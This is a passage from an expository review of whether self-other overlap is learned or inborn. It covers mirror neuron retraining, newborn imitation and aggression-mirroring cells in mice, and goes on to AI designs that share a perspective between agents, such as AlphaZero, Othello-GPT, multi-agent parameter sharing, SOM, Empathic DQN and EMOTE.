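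They measured this effect in 44 people and kept the 16 who showed it most clearly. Half of them then practised moving whichever finger they saw move. The other half practised moving the index finger when they saw a little finger move, and vice versa. Each person completed 864 trials. The reversed task was harder, with average reaction times of about 450 milliseconds against 275 for the matching task. When the researchers repeated the measurement a day later, the effect had not changed in the matching group but had reversed in the other group. Watching an index finger now had more effect on the little finger muscle, and watching a little finger had more effect on the index finger muscle. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.016).

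Both groups had seen and made each movement equally often, so neither watching nor moving alone can explain the reversal. The groups differed in how the movements they saw were paired with the movements they made. The sample was small, however, and the researchers had chosen people with clear mirror effects. People selected for extreme scores tend to score closer to average when tested again, but that would have weakened the effect in both groups rather than reversing it in one.

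Catmur and colleagues (2008) looked for the same reversal in the brain. For about 45 minutes on each of three days, ten people raised a hand when they saw a raised hand and a foot when they saw a raised foot, while another ten did the opposite. A day after the last session, they lay in a scanner and watched hands and feet without responding. The researchers examined four areas, the premotor and inferior parietal cortex on each side of the brain. All four responded more to hands than to feet in the matching group, and more to feet than to hands in the reversed group.

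The paper's explanation is that these areas contain more cells for moving the hand than for moving the foot. Seeing a hand normally activates the hand cells, but after reversed training, seeing a foot does. However, the study compared two groups after training rather than scanning the same people before and after, so it measured the change less directly than the finger study did.

Under the covariance rule, reversed training should have two effects. It should strengthen the link between seeing a foot and raising a hand, because the two coincide on half the trials and neither happens without the other. It should also weaken the link between seeing a hand and raising a hand, because these never coincide. Catmur and colleagues suspected that both effects occurred. In two of the four areas, the sight of a hand produced different amounts of activity in the two groups, as expected if the old link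 had weakened. But they point out that the matching group's extra practice could have caused the same difference.

### Training people with geometric shapes

A response to a foot might still depend on a special readiness to learn about bodies. Press, Catmur and colleagues therefore replaced the body parts with a green circle, a yellow hexagon, a red square and a blue triangle (*fMRI Evidence of 'Mirror' Responses to Geometric Shapes*, 2012). Their 21 participants learned by trial and error to make a different gesture for each shape, such as pointing or making a fist, and completed about 1,800 trials. A screen hid their hands, so they never saw themselves make the gestures.

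A group of cells usually responds less when it has just been active, and the test relied on this. In one scanning session, participants alternately looked at shapes and made gestures. Some participants, for example, had learned to make a fist when they saw the triangle. If the triangle now activated their cells for making a fist, those cells should respond less when a fist followed the triangle than when a fist followed the circle. Press and colleagues found this pattern in the premotor cortex.

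That result alone could mean that the shapes had become linked only to motor cells. In another session, participants alternately looked at shapes and watched videos of gestures, without moving. The response was again smaller for trained pairs, this time in both the premotor and the parietal cortex. During training, the participants' hands had been hidden, so they never saw a shape paired with its gesture. Press and colleagues conclude that the shapes had become linked to groups of cells that already responded to both seeing and making the gesture.

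Participants might instead have imagined their hands while training, but Press and colleagues reply that making a gesture would then have to call up its visual appearance, which is the kind of link in question. A circle and a pointing hand might also both bring to mind the word "point". Press and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that cells responding to the word would still count as mirror cells if they responded to both seeing and doing an action. That definition is reasonable, but it makes the result less informative about where the overlap lies, because a shared verbal concept is a different kind of overlap from a direct link between vision and movement.

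An earlier experiment by Press and others, which Cook and colleagues describe, measured behaviour instead. People usually open their own hand faster when they see a hand open, and seeing a robotic pincer open has a weaker effect. Participants spent about 50 minutes opening and closing their hands in time with the pincer. A day later, the pincer affected them as strongly as a human hand did.

### Did training change the mirror response itself?

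Reversed training might add a new response without altering the old one. Participants had to follow a rule such as "if index, move little", and that rule might have continued to influence them during the test. If so, the brain should still produce the normal mirror response first and the reversed one later. A 2013 study by Barchiesi and Cattaneo reported evidence for such a delay, but Cook and colleagues argue that its task measured responses to the direction of movement in space rather than to the particular finger. A later experiment found the effects of reversed training 200 milliseconds after the observed movement began, which was as early as researchers had seen any mirror response and leaves little time for a slower, rule-based process.

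The rats that learned two meanings for one tone kept their fear after learning to expect food, and it returned in the original chamber. People might similarly keep their old mirror links and use the reversed ones only in the laboratory. The finger study can't exclude this, because it used the same videos in training and testing. A test with videos of different hands, in a different room, would be more informative.

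All of these human experiments also rely on indirect measures. In 2014, Cook and colleagues wrote that nobody had systematically tested the effects of this kind of training on single mirror neurons in monkeys. The study that found neurons responding to pliers comes closest, but it was not designed to compare matched with mismatched training.

It is also unclear how reversing a mirror response affects a person. The neuroscientist Gregory Hickok argued that people with reversed responses presumably don't confuse one finger with another, so mirror neurons cannot be what enables us to understand actions. Press, Heyes and Kilner (2010), in *Learning to understand others' actions*, replied that no one had tested this, and that a learned response can be useful even if it did not evolve for that use. *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, a review published about a decade later, concludes that the brain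 areas involved help to distinguish such things as types of grip, but not to infer people's intentions.

### Does changing a response reveal its origin?

The most serious objection is that these experiments changed mirror responses in adults, who already had them. A response can be inherited and still change with experience. To address this gap, Catmur, Gillmeister and colleagues imagined raising an infant who could not see her own body. Devices would replace mirrors and adults who imitate her, and would show feet moving whenever she moved her hands. If the associative account is right, she should develop reversed mirror responses. They called this experiment cruel and trained adults instead.

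Press, Catmur and colleagues describe two versions of the rival explanation. Mirror neurons might be present at birth but open to change, or evolution might make them quicker to learn matching actions without preventing them from learning anything else. They mainly reply that an adaptation ought to be protected against chance experiences. If mirror neurons evolved to help animals understand one another, an hour or two of unusual training should not be able to make them respond to the wrong action, let alone to a hexagon. They add that no independent evidence supports either version.

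The argument from protection is weaker than it looks. Evolution can protect a trait only against disturbances that were common enough to matter, and monkeys' ancestors never faced anything like 864 trials of moving the wrong finger on instruction. If normal life always supplies matching experience, a flexible mechanism would be just as reliable as a rigid one. Heyes told BrainFacts, in *What Scientists Learned Amid the Fluctuating Fad in Mirror Neurons Research*, that "it's very easy to make mirror neurons" and very easy to stop them from working as mirror neurons. The retraining studies give good evidence for the second claim. The best evidence for the first is the new responses to shapes, tools and sounds, though these too appeared in brains that already had mirror neurons.

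Even so, the reversals show that the overlap in these areas is not hardwired, at least if the training changed the mirror response itself. Researchers still debate whether inherited predispositions guide the learning, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Newborns can provide more direct evidence on this question than adults can.

### Contingency can also separate self from other

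Correlated experience can help the brain tell self from other, because a person's own movements predict what they see and feel much more exactly than anyone else's movements do. *Brain mechanisms underlying self-other distinction for bodily self-recognition* (Oka and Isoda, 2026) reviews evidence that the brain uses this difference. In the rubber hand illusion, a person watches someone stroke a rubber hand while their own hand, hidden from view, receives the same strokes at the same time, and they soon begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. In monkeys, some parietal neurons that track the position of the arm begin to track a realistic false arm after synchronous stroking, and quickly stop tracking it when the strokes are no longer synchronous.

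Oka and Isoda propose that the brain combines three cues: whether a body looks like one's own, whether its movements and sensations match what one would predict, and whether one sees it from a first-person viewpoint. If the cues are independent, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{self}\mid X)}{P(\text{other}\mid X)} = \frac{P(\text{self})}{P(\text{other})}\times r_{\text{app}}\times r_{\text{con}}\times r_{\text{per}}$$

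where $X$ is the evidence and each $r$ is how much more likely one cue would be if the body were one's own. To take some invented numbers, suppose that self and other are equally likely at the start, that a rubber hand looks somewhat wrong ($r_{\text{app}} = 0.5$) and that it lies where one's own hand might be ($r_{\text{per}} = 2$). These two cues cancel. If synchronous strokes are ten times more likely for one's own hand, the probability that the hand is one's own is 10/11, or about 91%. If the strokes are out of time and the ratio is 1/10, the probability falls to about 9%.

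So far this is a proposal about how the brain might work. Oka and Isoda tested it on a simulation of 25 neurons, whose activity they generated from a signal that moved between "self" and "other". Their method recovered the signal from the activity, which shows that researchers could look for such a signal in real recordings, but the simulation doesn't show that the brain computes one.

Recordings from pairs of monkeys sitting face to face show that shared and separate codes can coexist. Some cells are mirror neurons, some respond mainly to the monkey's own actions, and others respond mainly to its partner's. Experience could in principle contribute to all three types. A loose correlation between one's own actions and similar actions by others would be enough to link them, while the much tighter correlation between a movement and its visible result could mark that movement as one's own. The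 retraining experiments tested only how experience links one's own actions to those of others.

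## Is there evidence that mirror responses are inborn?

To find out where mirror responses come from, researchers have studied newborns, and animals that have never performed the action they are watching.

*The functions of imitative behaviour in humans* (Farmer, Ciaunica and Hamilton, 2018) describes the adaptation view of mirror responses. On this view, the pressure to understand and imitate others led natural selection to favour genetic mechanisms that link the sight of an action to the command for performing it, starting before birth.

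The view's best-known defenders include Giacomo Rizzolatti and Vittorio Gallese, two of the discoverers of mirror neurons. *Mirroring, mindreading and smart behaviour-reading* (Borg, 2017) collects some of their statements. Gallese described mirror activity as "nature's way of getting the observer into the same 'mental shoes'" as the person observed. With the philosopher Alvin Goldman, he suggested that seeing someone grasp a cup activates the observer's own plan for grasping it, that the observer "tags" this plan as the other person's, and that the plan then reveals what that person intends. In 2009 Rizzolatti, Fogassi and Gallese wrote that mirroring may be the most basic mechanism for understanding intentions.

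These claims are mostly about what mirror neurons do, and a useful response could be either inherited or learned. The adaptation view also needs evidence that the match between observed and performed actions exists before experience could have produced it.

### Do newborns imitate?

Newborns can't see their own faces, so a newborn who copies a facial gesture has had little chance to learn which movement goes with which sight. In 1977 the psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported such copying in infants two to three weeks old. In their first experiment, an adult pushed out his lips, stuck out his tongue, opened his mouth or moved his fingers in front of six infants. Judges who saw only videos of the infants did better than chance at picking the gesture the adult had made. In the second experiment, 12 infants had a pacifier in their mouths while they watched, so they couldn't respond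 until the adult had stopped. Once the pacifier was out, they stuck out their tongues more after seeing the adult do so, and the same was true of opening their mouths.

Meltzoff and Moore proposed that infants are born with a common code for the movements they see and the movements they feel, which would be an inborn self-other overlap. They later reported that infants only minutes old matched movements they saw, according to *Testing the arousal hypothesis of neonatal imitation in infant rhesus macaques*.

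Other laboratories had mixed results. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes a review by Moshe Anisfeld of 26 experiments, which included 76 tests of particular gestures. Infants copied the gesture significantly in 28 of the tests. If newborns never imitated, about two tests should have come out positive by chance, so luck alone can't explain the total, though unpublished failures might explain part of it. Tongue protrusion had the highest success rate, with 12 successes in 23 tests, while mouth opening succeeded in only 3 of 16. All 11 failed tests of tongue protrusion showed the gesture for less than 40 seconds, and all those that showed it for more than a minute succeeded.

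Defenders of newborn imitation can reasonably reply that short demonstrations miss a real effect. But longer demonstrations also give infants more time to become excited, and infants may stick out their tongues at anything that interests them. An infant who did this would appear to imitate tongue protrusion and no other gesture. Good evidence for a general matching system would therefore need to show that infants make each of at least two gestures more often after seeing that gesture than after seeing the other.

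Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2016. They showed 11 gestures to 106 infants at one, three, six and nine weeks of age, and checked whether infants made each gesture more often after seeing it than after seeing the others. They found no evidence of imitation. In 2018 Meltzoff's group reanalysed the data, found that infants did copy tongue protrusion, and argued that the other gestures were unsuitable for testing newborns. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* adds that most of the studies that found nothing had tested infants more than a week old. But age can't be the whole explanation, because the infants in the 1977 experiments were also more than a week old.

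A meta-analysis by Davis, Redshaw and colleagues (2021) combined 336 results from 33 samples of newborns. On average, the infants imitated, and the effect was fairly large (0.68 standard deviations). But results varied widely between studies. Which research group ran the study helped to explain this variation, while none of 13 factors suggested by earlier reviews did. Some groups may use better methods that nobody has identified, or some may have made choices in collecting and analysing data that produced an effect where none exists. More studies by the same groups would not settle this, but a joint study by believers and sceptics, with the methods fixed in advance, might.

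The evidence from monkeys is also disputed. In 2006 Pier Francesco Ferrari and colleagues showed 21 newborn macaques human facial and hand gestures. On the third day of life, the infants copied tongue protrusion and lip smacking, which is a friendly signal among macaques. The copying appeared only during a short period. In 2019 Jonathan Redshaw reanalysed data from a later study of newborn macaques and found no evidence of imitation.

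Even if newborns imitate, this doesn't show that they have mirror neurons. Researchers have tried to measure the brain response more directly with EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp. One rhythm, the mu rhythm, weakens both when a person acts and when the person watches someone else act. Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016), in *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, report that EEG studies of newborn macaques have given the adaptation view some support. But they warn that EEG cannot distinguish mirror neurons from two neighbouring sets of cells, one active during action and the other during observation. They found no concrete evidence of mirror neurons in human infants.

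### Mice that watch fights

The best evidence for an inborn mirror response comes from the hypothalamus, an evolutionarily ancient structure deep in the brain that has nothing to do with copying gestures. *Hypothalamic neurons that mirror aggression* (Yang, Bayless and colleagues, 2023) reports recordings in male mice from a small region of the hypothalamus where earlier work had found cells that trigger attacks. Nearly the same cells were active when a mouse fought an intruder and when it watched two other mice fight through a transparent screen. The cells did not respond when a mouse watched others sniffing, grooming or running on a wheel.

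*Scientists discover mirror neurons in mice and find they're tuned to aggression* (Bai, 2023) reports that these neurons responded to fights even in mice that had never fought or seen a fight. This is hard to explain by correlated experience, since these mice had never had the chance to see fighting while they fought. However, they may still have scuffled with their littermates, so a stricter test would use mice raised alone.

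The cells responded to smell in fighting mice but to sight in watching mice, whose response disappeared when the researchers turned off the lights. Two different senses must therefore connect to the same cells, so the overlap can't come from an input code that is the same for self and other.

Such connections may be much easier to inherit than those of a mirror neuron for grasping. A grasping neuron has to link the sight of a particular grip to the commands that produce it. A hypothalamic neuron could simply respond to any sign of a fight, whether the smell of a rival or the sight of two mice attacking each other. Nirao Shah, the senior researcher, similarly suggested that the cells assess what kind of aggressive situation the mouse is in. If so, the mice have an inborn self-other overlap for something like a state of aggression, but it remains open whether matching between particular movements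 is inborn.

A second laboratory has confirmed the overlap. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) recorded a closely related group of cells while the same mice fought and then watched a fight. The cells' combined activity rose and stayed high in both cases, as if it reflected how aggressive the mouse felt. About 70% of the cells that contributed to this signal were the same in both conditions. However, all of these mice had social and sexual experience, and the researchers had selected the ones that attacked other males, so the experiment doesn't test whether the overlap is inborn. The strength of the connections between the cells also varied among genetically identical mice, which suggests that experience may alter them.

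*Aggression experience and observation promote shared behavioral and neural changes* extended the comparison to many areas below the cortex. Watching a fight produced widespread activity similar to that seen during fighting, but signals related to learning about reward and threat differed.

Even if the hypothalamic response is inborn, experience helps determine whether a mouse acts on what it sees. In *Familiarity Gates Socially Transmitted Aggression via the Medial Amygdala*, Adjei, Qasem and colleagues (2025) let male mice watch either a mouse they had grown up with or a stranger. After seeing a familiar mouse attack, 92.6% of the observers attacked an intruder themselves, compared with 33.3% of those that had watched a familiar mouse that did not attack. Watching a stranger attack did not make observers more aggressive.

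All of these findings come from males. In females, the same hypothalamic cells do not trigger aggression. In Careaga's *Mouse Brain Cells Activate When They Witness a Fight*, the neuroscientist Nancy Padilla-Coreano says researchers should next find out whether the mirroring also differs between the sexes.

### Inheriting the lessons instead of the match

Evolution could also make mirror neurons develop reliably without specifying which sight goes with which movement. In 2009 Marco Del Giudice, Valeria Manera and Christian Keysers proposed that infants inherit habits that give them the experience mirror neurons need to develop. They pointed out that infants like to look at hands and that they repeat movements rhythmically, perhaps at a rate that suits learning at the connections between nerve cells. Farmer and colleagues cite further evidence that newborns move their hands more when they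 can see them and try to keep them in view, and that four-month-olds spend about 40% of their waking time looking at their own hands.

Under the covariance rule from the previous section, such a habit could speed up the learning of a link between seeing and doing. Suppose an infant is grasping 30% of the time and sees a grasp only when it looks at its own grasping hand. If it looks at the hand 10% of the time, seeing and doing coincide at a rate of 0.03, compared with 0.009 if they were independent. The link grows in proportion to the difference, 0.021. If the infant looks 40% of the time, the two rates become 0.12 and 0.036, and the difference is 0.084. The link then grows four times as fast, although the infant grasps no more often and its learning rule is the same.

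On this proposal, genes change an infant's training data, and the infant learns the match from that data. In the imagined experiment with the moving feet, the habit of watching would only make the infant learn the wrong match faster. A response can therefore appear early in every member of a species and still depend on correlated experience, so universality is poor evidence that a response is inborn.

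The proposal works less well for facial expressions, because infants would have to learn them mostly from other people, whose behaviour varies. Farmer and colleagues cite studies in which German mothers tried to keep up cheerful exchanges with their infants, while Gusii mothers in Kenya tried to keep theirs calm. If mirror responses to faces are learned, they should be weaker than those to hands and vary more from person to person. Farmer and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this.

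It is also unclear whether the habit of watching hands evolved to produce mirror neurons. Infants need to watch their hands to learn to reach for things, and this alone could explain the habit. Mirror neurons would then be a by-product of learning to reach.

### Learned responses can still be useful

Where a response comes from and what it is good for are separate questions. *Tinbergen on mirror neurons* (Heyes, 2014) draws on the biologist Niko Tinbergen's distinction between how a behaviour develops in an individual, how it evolved, what causes it and what it is good for. Readers, for example, constantly use the link between the letter *b* and its sound, which they learned rather than inherited. Farmer and colleagues argue that a learned behaviour can have a function in the strict sense if some process of selection, not necessarily genetic, has preserved it for its effects.

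Some evidence suggests that learning to perform an action helps infants to understand it. Robson and Kuhlmeier describe an experiment in which three-month-olds, too young to grasp well, wore Velcro mittens that let them pick up toys. Afterwards, when they saw an adult reach for one toy, they expected the adult to reach for it again, even if the toy had moved. Infants without this practice did not, and in a related study, watching someone else use the mittens didn't help. But infants also attribute goals to non-human agents and to movements that no body could make, so they must have other ways to recognise a goal. These experiments also did not record mirror neurons.

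Borg suggests that mirror neurons have a more modest function than reading intentions. Suppose a woman in running clothes, red-faced and out of breath, fills a glass from a tap. An observer might infer that she is thirsty, or might have learned that people in this situation usually drink. Mirror neurons could support the second kind of prediction without representing anyone's thirst. Borg thinks the mirror system is largely, perhaps entirely, learned.

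The mouse experiments show more directly that the cells have a function. When Yang and colleagues silenced the cells, mice attacked intruders about a third as often. When they activated the cells, males attacked females and threatened their own reflections. The cells therefore help to cause a mouse's own aggression. These results don't show that the cells help a mouse to understand a fight between others, which is the kind of function the adaptation view emphasises.

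Recent recordings have also changed the description of what mirror neurons do. *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions prevails in macaque ventral premotor mirror neurons* reports that most of the coding in these cells differs between observing an action and performing it. A cell can therefore fire in both conditions without representing the action the same way. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists just settled a decades-old debate about the brain's mirror neurons*, describes a study in which the cells followed the continuous course of a movement and not just its goal. Such a cell could help an animal anticipate or copy a movement, whether or not it inherited the response.

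### Where the debate stands

Reviewers still disagree about the origin of mirror neurons. *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* concludes that research has confirmed the importance of general associative learning, as opposed to learning that is genetically biased towards matching actions. *Mirror neurons 30 years later*, a 2022 review by Gallese's group (Bonini, Rotunno and colleagues), accepts that experience tunes these cells but argues that learning shapes an architecture already specified by genes.

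Bonini and colleagues give two main reasons to think mirror responses are inborn. First, some neurons in songbirds respond both when a bird sings and when it hears a similar song. If these cells share an evolutionary origin with mammalian mirror neurons, genes probably guide the development of both. But a bird hears itself whenever it sings, so correlated experience could produce the same cells. Second, a genetic variant in monkeys is linked to a lack of cells in one frontal area that respond to others' actions, but not to any problem in associative learning. This is stronger evidence, because it separates the social response from the general ability to learn. However, the finding comes from a single monkey that behaved unusually in other ways, and a monkey that pays little attention to others would also have less of the experience that the associative account requires.

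Bonini and colleagues write that the question will stay open until someone records single neurons very early in development. They doubt that even those recordings would settle it, because the experience that tunes these cells may begin before birth.

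## Which network designs make self and other overlap by construction?

The designers of an artificial network know which weights each input passes through, so they can work out before training whether the network must represent self and other alike. Few designs force this in general, and most guarantee overlap only in one comparison, such as between a player's own turn and the opponent's turn.

### Showing each player its own side of the board

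*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The program uses one network for both sides. The network's input is a stack of board-sized grids. In chess, six grids mark the pieces of the player to move, one for each type of piece, and six more mark the opponent's. After every move, the program swaps the two sets and turns the board around, so the network always receives the position from the viewpoint of the player to move.

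Suppose White is to move in one position and Black is to move in another, which is the first with the colours swapped and the board turned around. AlphaZero's piece grids are identical for the two positions. If these grids were the only input, every layer would produce the same output for both positions whatever its weights were, so the invariance would be built in. But AlphaZero also receives a grid that gives the colour of the player to move, and the network can use it to treat White and Black differently, which is sometimes necessary. In Go, White gets extra points, called komi, for moving second, so the same arrangement of stones can be winning for one colour and losing for the other.

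In chess, the two players' views match even less closely. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the program flips the board both horizontally and vertically when Black is to play. White's king then starts to the right of the queen and Black's to the left, so the network has to learn that the two arrangements are equivalent. KataGo, a later Go program, comes closer to treating the two players identically. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), its inputs mark stones as "own" or "opponent" and give komi from the current player's perspective. These inputs stay the same if the players swap stones, turn and komi.

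This invariance holds only between turns. Within one position, a player's own rook and the opponent's rook appear in different grids, which have different weights, and nothing forces the network to represent them alike. The two players share the role of "player to move", so when AlphaZero looks ahead to an opponent's reply, it gives the network the opponent's problem in the same form as its own.

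### Othello-GPT learned the same perspective

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move captures the opposing discs it traps in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to produce a legal next move from a list of earlier moves, each written as a square such as "A4". Nobody gave the network the rules, the board or the colour of the player making each move.

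The study then used probes to test whether the network represented the board anyway. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were poor at telling whether a square was black, white or empty, but non-linear probes did well. This suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form.

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Neel Nanda describes finding a simpler explanation by looking at individual neurons, some of which fired on every other move. One responded on odd moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when D1 was black and E2 was white. Black plays the odd moves, so on every turn the neuron responded to an opponent's disc on D1 and the current player's disc on E2. Nanda then trained a linear probe on odd moves alone. It was almost perfect on those moves, and it worked reasonably well on even moves once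 Nanda reversed its answers.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested this systematically. In the last layer they probed, the results were:

| What the probe had to read for each square | Type of probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 74.4% |
| Black, white or empty | Non-linear | 98.3% |
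| Mine, yours or empty | Linear | 99.5% |

The first probe failed because a disc's colour depends on the product of two features, and a linear probe can add features but cannot multiply them. Let $m$ be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black when $mt = 1$ and white when $mt = -1$. A non-linear probe can compute this product, and Nanda suspects that the original non-linear probes did.

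The network also used this code to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues changed its activity so that an opponent's disc registered as the player's own, then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.7 without the change. They also found attention heads (the parts of a transformer that copy information between positions in a sequence) that drew only on the current player's moves, and others that drew only on the opponent's. Both kinds therefore switched from one player's moves to the other's every turn.

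Two other papers support the finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same encoding even in a single-layer network, and *MetaOthello* (2026) reports it in networks trained on variants of the game.

AlphaZero and Othello-GPT each use one network to play both sides, but only AlphaZero's programmers supplied the player's perspective. Othello-GPT had to learn it. A linear probe on an untrained copy scored about 35%, well below the 62% from always guessing each square's most common state at that stage of the game. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since the two networks differ in layout and in training. AlphaZero trained to win, while Othello-GPT trained on random legal moves with no reward for winning. Still, Othello-GPT shows that a network can learn a shared perspective without a designer building it in.

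Compression explains this result better than correlated experience does. As Nanda points out, Black's legal moves become White's if every disc changes colour. With a "mine or yours" code, the network therefore needs to learn the rules for legal moves only once, rather than once for each colour as a "black or white" code would require. Correlated experience doesn't fit the result very well because Black and White never move at the same time.

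### One network for many agents

When many artificial agents learn together, designers often train a single network for all of them, a practice called parameter sharing. The network maps each agent's observations to that agent's action, and every agent's experience changes the same weights. Two agents with identical observations must therefore produce identical network activity.

This guarantee connects one agent's view of itself with another agent's view of itself, but doesn't cover how either represents the other. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 900 agents on a grid and gave them one network. Each agent's input was five binary digits, which recorded whether the agent and each of its four neighbours had cooperated or defected in the previous round. The agent's own action had a separate input with separate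 weights, so the shared network could represent "I defected" and "my neighbour defected" quite differently.

An identity label, an extra input that tells the network which agent it is serving, can remove even the first guarantee. Suppose a neuron computes

$$\max(0,\; a + 10\ell - 10)$$

where $a$ is an observation between 0 and 1, and $\ell$ is 1 for one particular agent and 0 for everyone else. For that agent, the activation is $a$. For all the others it is 0, so the neuron works for one agent only. With enough such neurons, training can create a private network for each agent inside the shared one. It has no reason to do so if all the agents need the same behaviour, but a label makes separation possible wherever separation pays.

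Sharing can also have drawbacks. Weng and Lee's agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. Two cooperators each earned 1, two defectors earned nothing, and when a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned $1 + D$ and the cooperator lost $D$. During training, agents sometimes explored by trying actions that the network rated lower. The more they explored, the less they cooperated afterwards, especially when $D$ was large. The network's estimates of the value of cooperating and of defecting also converged until they were nearly equal.

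Weng and Lee attribute much of the problem to sharing, because each agent's exploratory moves change the network that all the others use. To test this, they divided the agents into ten groups with separate networks. When all the agents shared one network, the largest $D$ at which cooperation survived fell steadily as exploration increased. With separate groups, it fell at first, then partly recovered. However, the grouped agents cooperated much less to begin with, so Weng and Lee set the threshold for cooperation surviving at 15% for the groups and 55% for the shared network. The result is therefore weak evidence that less sharing helps.

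Adding the current amount of exploration and the stage of training to the input also helped. Cooperation then stayed stable as exploration rose, even though sharing was not reduced, so missing information was at least part of the problem. Weng and Lee did not test identity labels, and the representations that became entangled were those of cooperation and defection, so the study does not directly measure self-other overlap.

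### Using one's own policy to read another's goal

An agent's policy is its rule, usually a network, for choosing an action in a given situation. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) introduces Self Other-Modeling (SOM), a method in which an agent also uses its own policy to infer what another player wants.

The policy network takes in the state of the game, the goal of the player who is acting and the goal of the other player. To choose its own move, an agent enters its own goal in the first goal slot and its current guess about the other player's goal in the second. After the other player moves, the agent runs the same network with the roles swapped. It marks the other player as the one acting, puts its guess $\tilde z$ in the first slot and its own goal $z$ in the second, and calculates how probable the observed action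 $a$ would have been. It then adjusts the guess to make that action more probable:

$$\tilde z \leftarrow \tilde z + \eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial \tilde z}\,\log \pi_w(a \mid s_{\text{other}},\, \tilde z,\, z)$$

Here $\pi_w$ is the policy with weights $w$, and $s_{\text{other}}$ is the state as the other player would see it. This step changes part of the input while holding the weights fixed, the reverse of ordinary training. The agents usually took ten such steps after each observed move. The weights changed only at the end of a game, in response to the agent's own reward.

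SOM guarantees overlap between acting and inferring, whatever the network's weights. When the network represents the other player as being in a corner and wanting orange coins, its activity is the same as it would be if the agent itself were in that corner, wanted orange coins and had the same history. The program outside the network tracks which runs are for acting and which are for inferring. Within a single run, however, the agent's goal and the other player's goal enter through different inputs, so the network may encode them differently.

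In a cooperative game, two players collected coins of three colours, and each had a secret target colour. Both earned more for coins of either target colour and lost points for the third. SOM agents picked up significantly more coins of their partner's colour than of the penalised colour, while agents of three other designs picked up equal numbers of the two. Two of those designs had a separate output or network that predicted the partner's next action correctly about half the time, but this was not enough to reveal which coins the partner wanted.

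SOM also worked when two players competed for scarce ingredients. SOM agents won about 75–80% of games against the other designs, which won about 15–20%. But an agent that received its opponent's true goal beat SOM by a large margin.

The advantage was smaller in a third game, in which one player had to stand on a switch while the other walked through a door. An agent could use its own policy to understand its partner only after learning both roles, so the designers withheld identity labels, which would have let each agent specialise in one role and recognise what its partner usually did. Across the three games, SOM agents inferred the right goal in roughly 60–80% of episodes.

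The method assumes that the other player would act as the agent would if it had the same goal. It also treats the agent's true goal as known to the other player, although that player has to guess it too. Raileanu and colleagues left the case of players who differ from the agent for future work.

### Using one's own values for another's situation

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, applied the same idea to values. Their method, Empathic DQN, extends a standard kind of agent that learns $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each move, the program constructs an imaginary state in which the agent and another individual have changed places, and uses the agent's own $Q$ to estimate how good that state would be. It then combines the two estimates:

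$$y = \beta\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big] + (1-\beta)\,\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s'_{\text{swap}},a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $\beta$ sets the agent's selfishness. A second network learns to predict $y$ and chooses the actions. If $\beta = 1$, the swapped state has no effect on behaviour. Using one's own values to judge another's situation is therefore one design choice, and acting on that judgement is another.

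In the first test, a simulated robot shared a room with a cat, and a collision could harm either of them. The robot earned a point for every step it survived, so it learned to give a low value to positions where the cat was about to hit it. When the robot and the cat were swapped, positions where the robot was about to hit the cat got a similarly low value. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for less time, because harming the cat removed the only danger in the room.

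In the second test, a robot and a human could both collect batteries. The first battery each collected was worth 1.0 to them, the second 0.9, and so on, so a robot with three batteries would gain only 0.7 from another, while a human with none would gain 1.0. Robots that weighted both sides equally ($\beta = 0.5$) produced the most equal division. At $\beta = 0.25$, robots collected less than the human.

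The programmers wrote the swap by hand, and it worked even when the cat was out of the robot's sight. The swap also assumes that both parties value the same things. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that is rewarded for plugging itself into a wall socket, which would not benefit a cat.

Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2024), in *EMOTE*, relaxed this assumption. EMOTE first passes the other agent's situation through an "imagination network", which translates it into a situation that the learner understands. It then applies a copy of the learner's own $Q$. If the learner collects red pellets and the other agent collects green ones, a good translation turns green pellets red. Training changes only the imagination network, using the loss

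$$L = (1-\delta)\,L_{\text{action}} + \delta\,\lVert s - s_e\rVert_1$$

where $s$ is the other agent's situation, $s_e$ is the translated version, and $\delta$ sets the balance between the two terms. $L_{\text{action}}$ is small when the learner, placed in $s_e$, would probably do what the other agent actually did. The last term discourages unnecessary changes. The trained network did recolour the other agent's pellets to match the learner's, and it often turned the learner's own pellets into bare floor, since the other agent had no interest in them.

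Senadeera and colleagues then rewarded the learner partly according to the values it had inferred for others. In one game, only the learner could open a door that blocked one of the other agent's pellets. It opened the door in about 40% of games, compared with 9% for a selfish learner and 17% for an earlier method. In another game, the learner could earn points by harming the other agent. Harm fell from 29% to 10–12%, but the learner's win rate also fell, from 73% to 44–47%.

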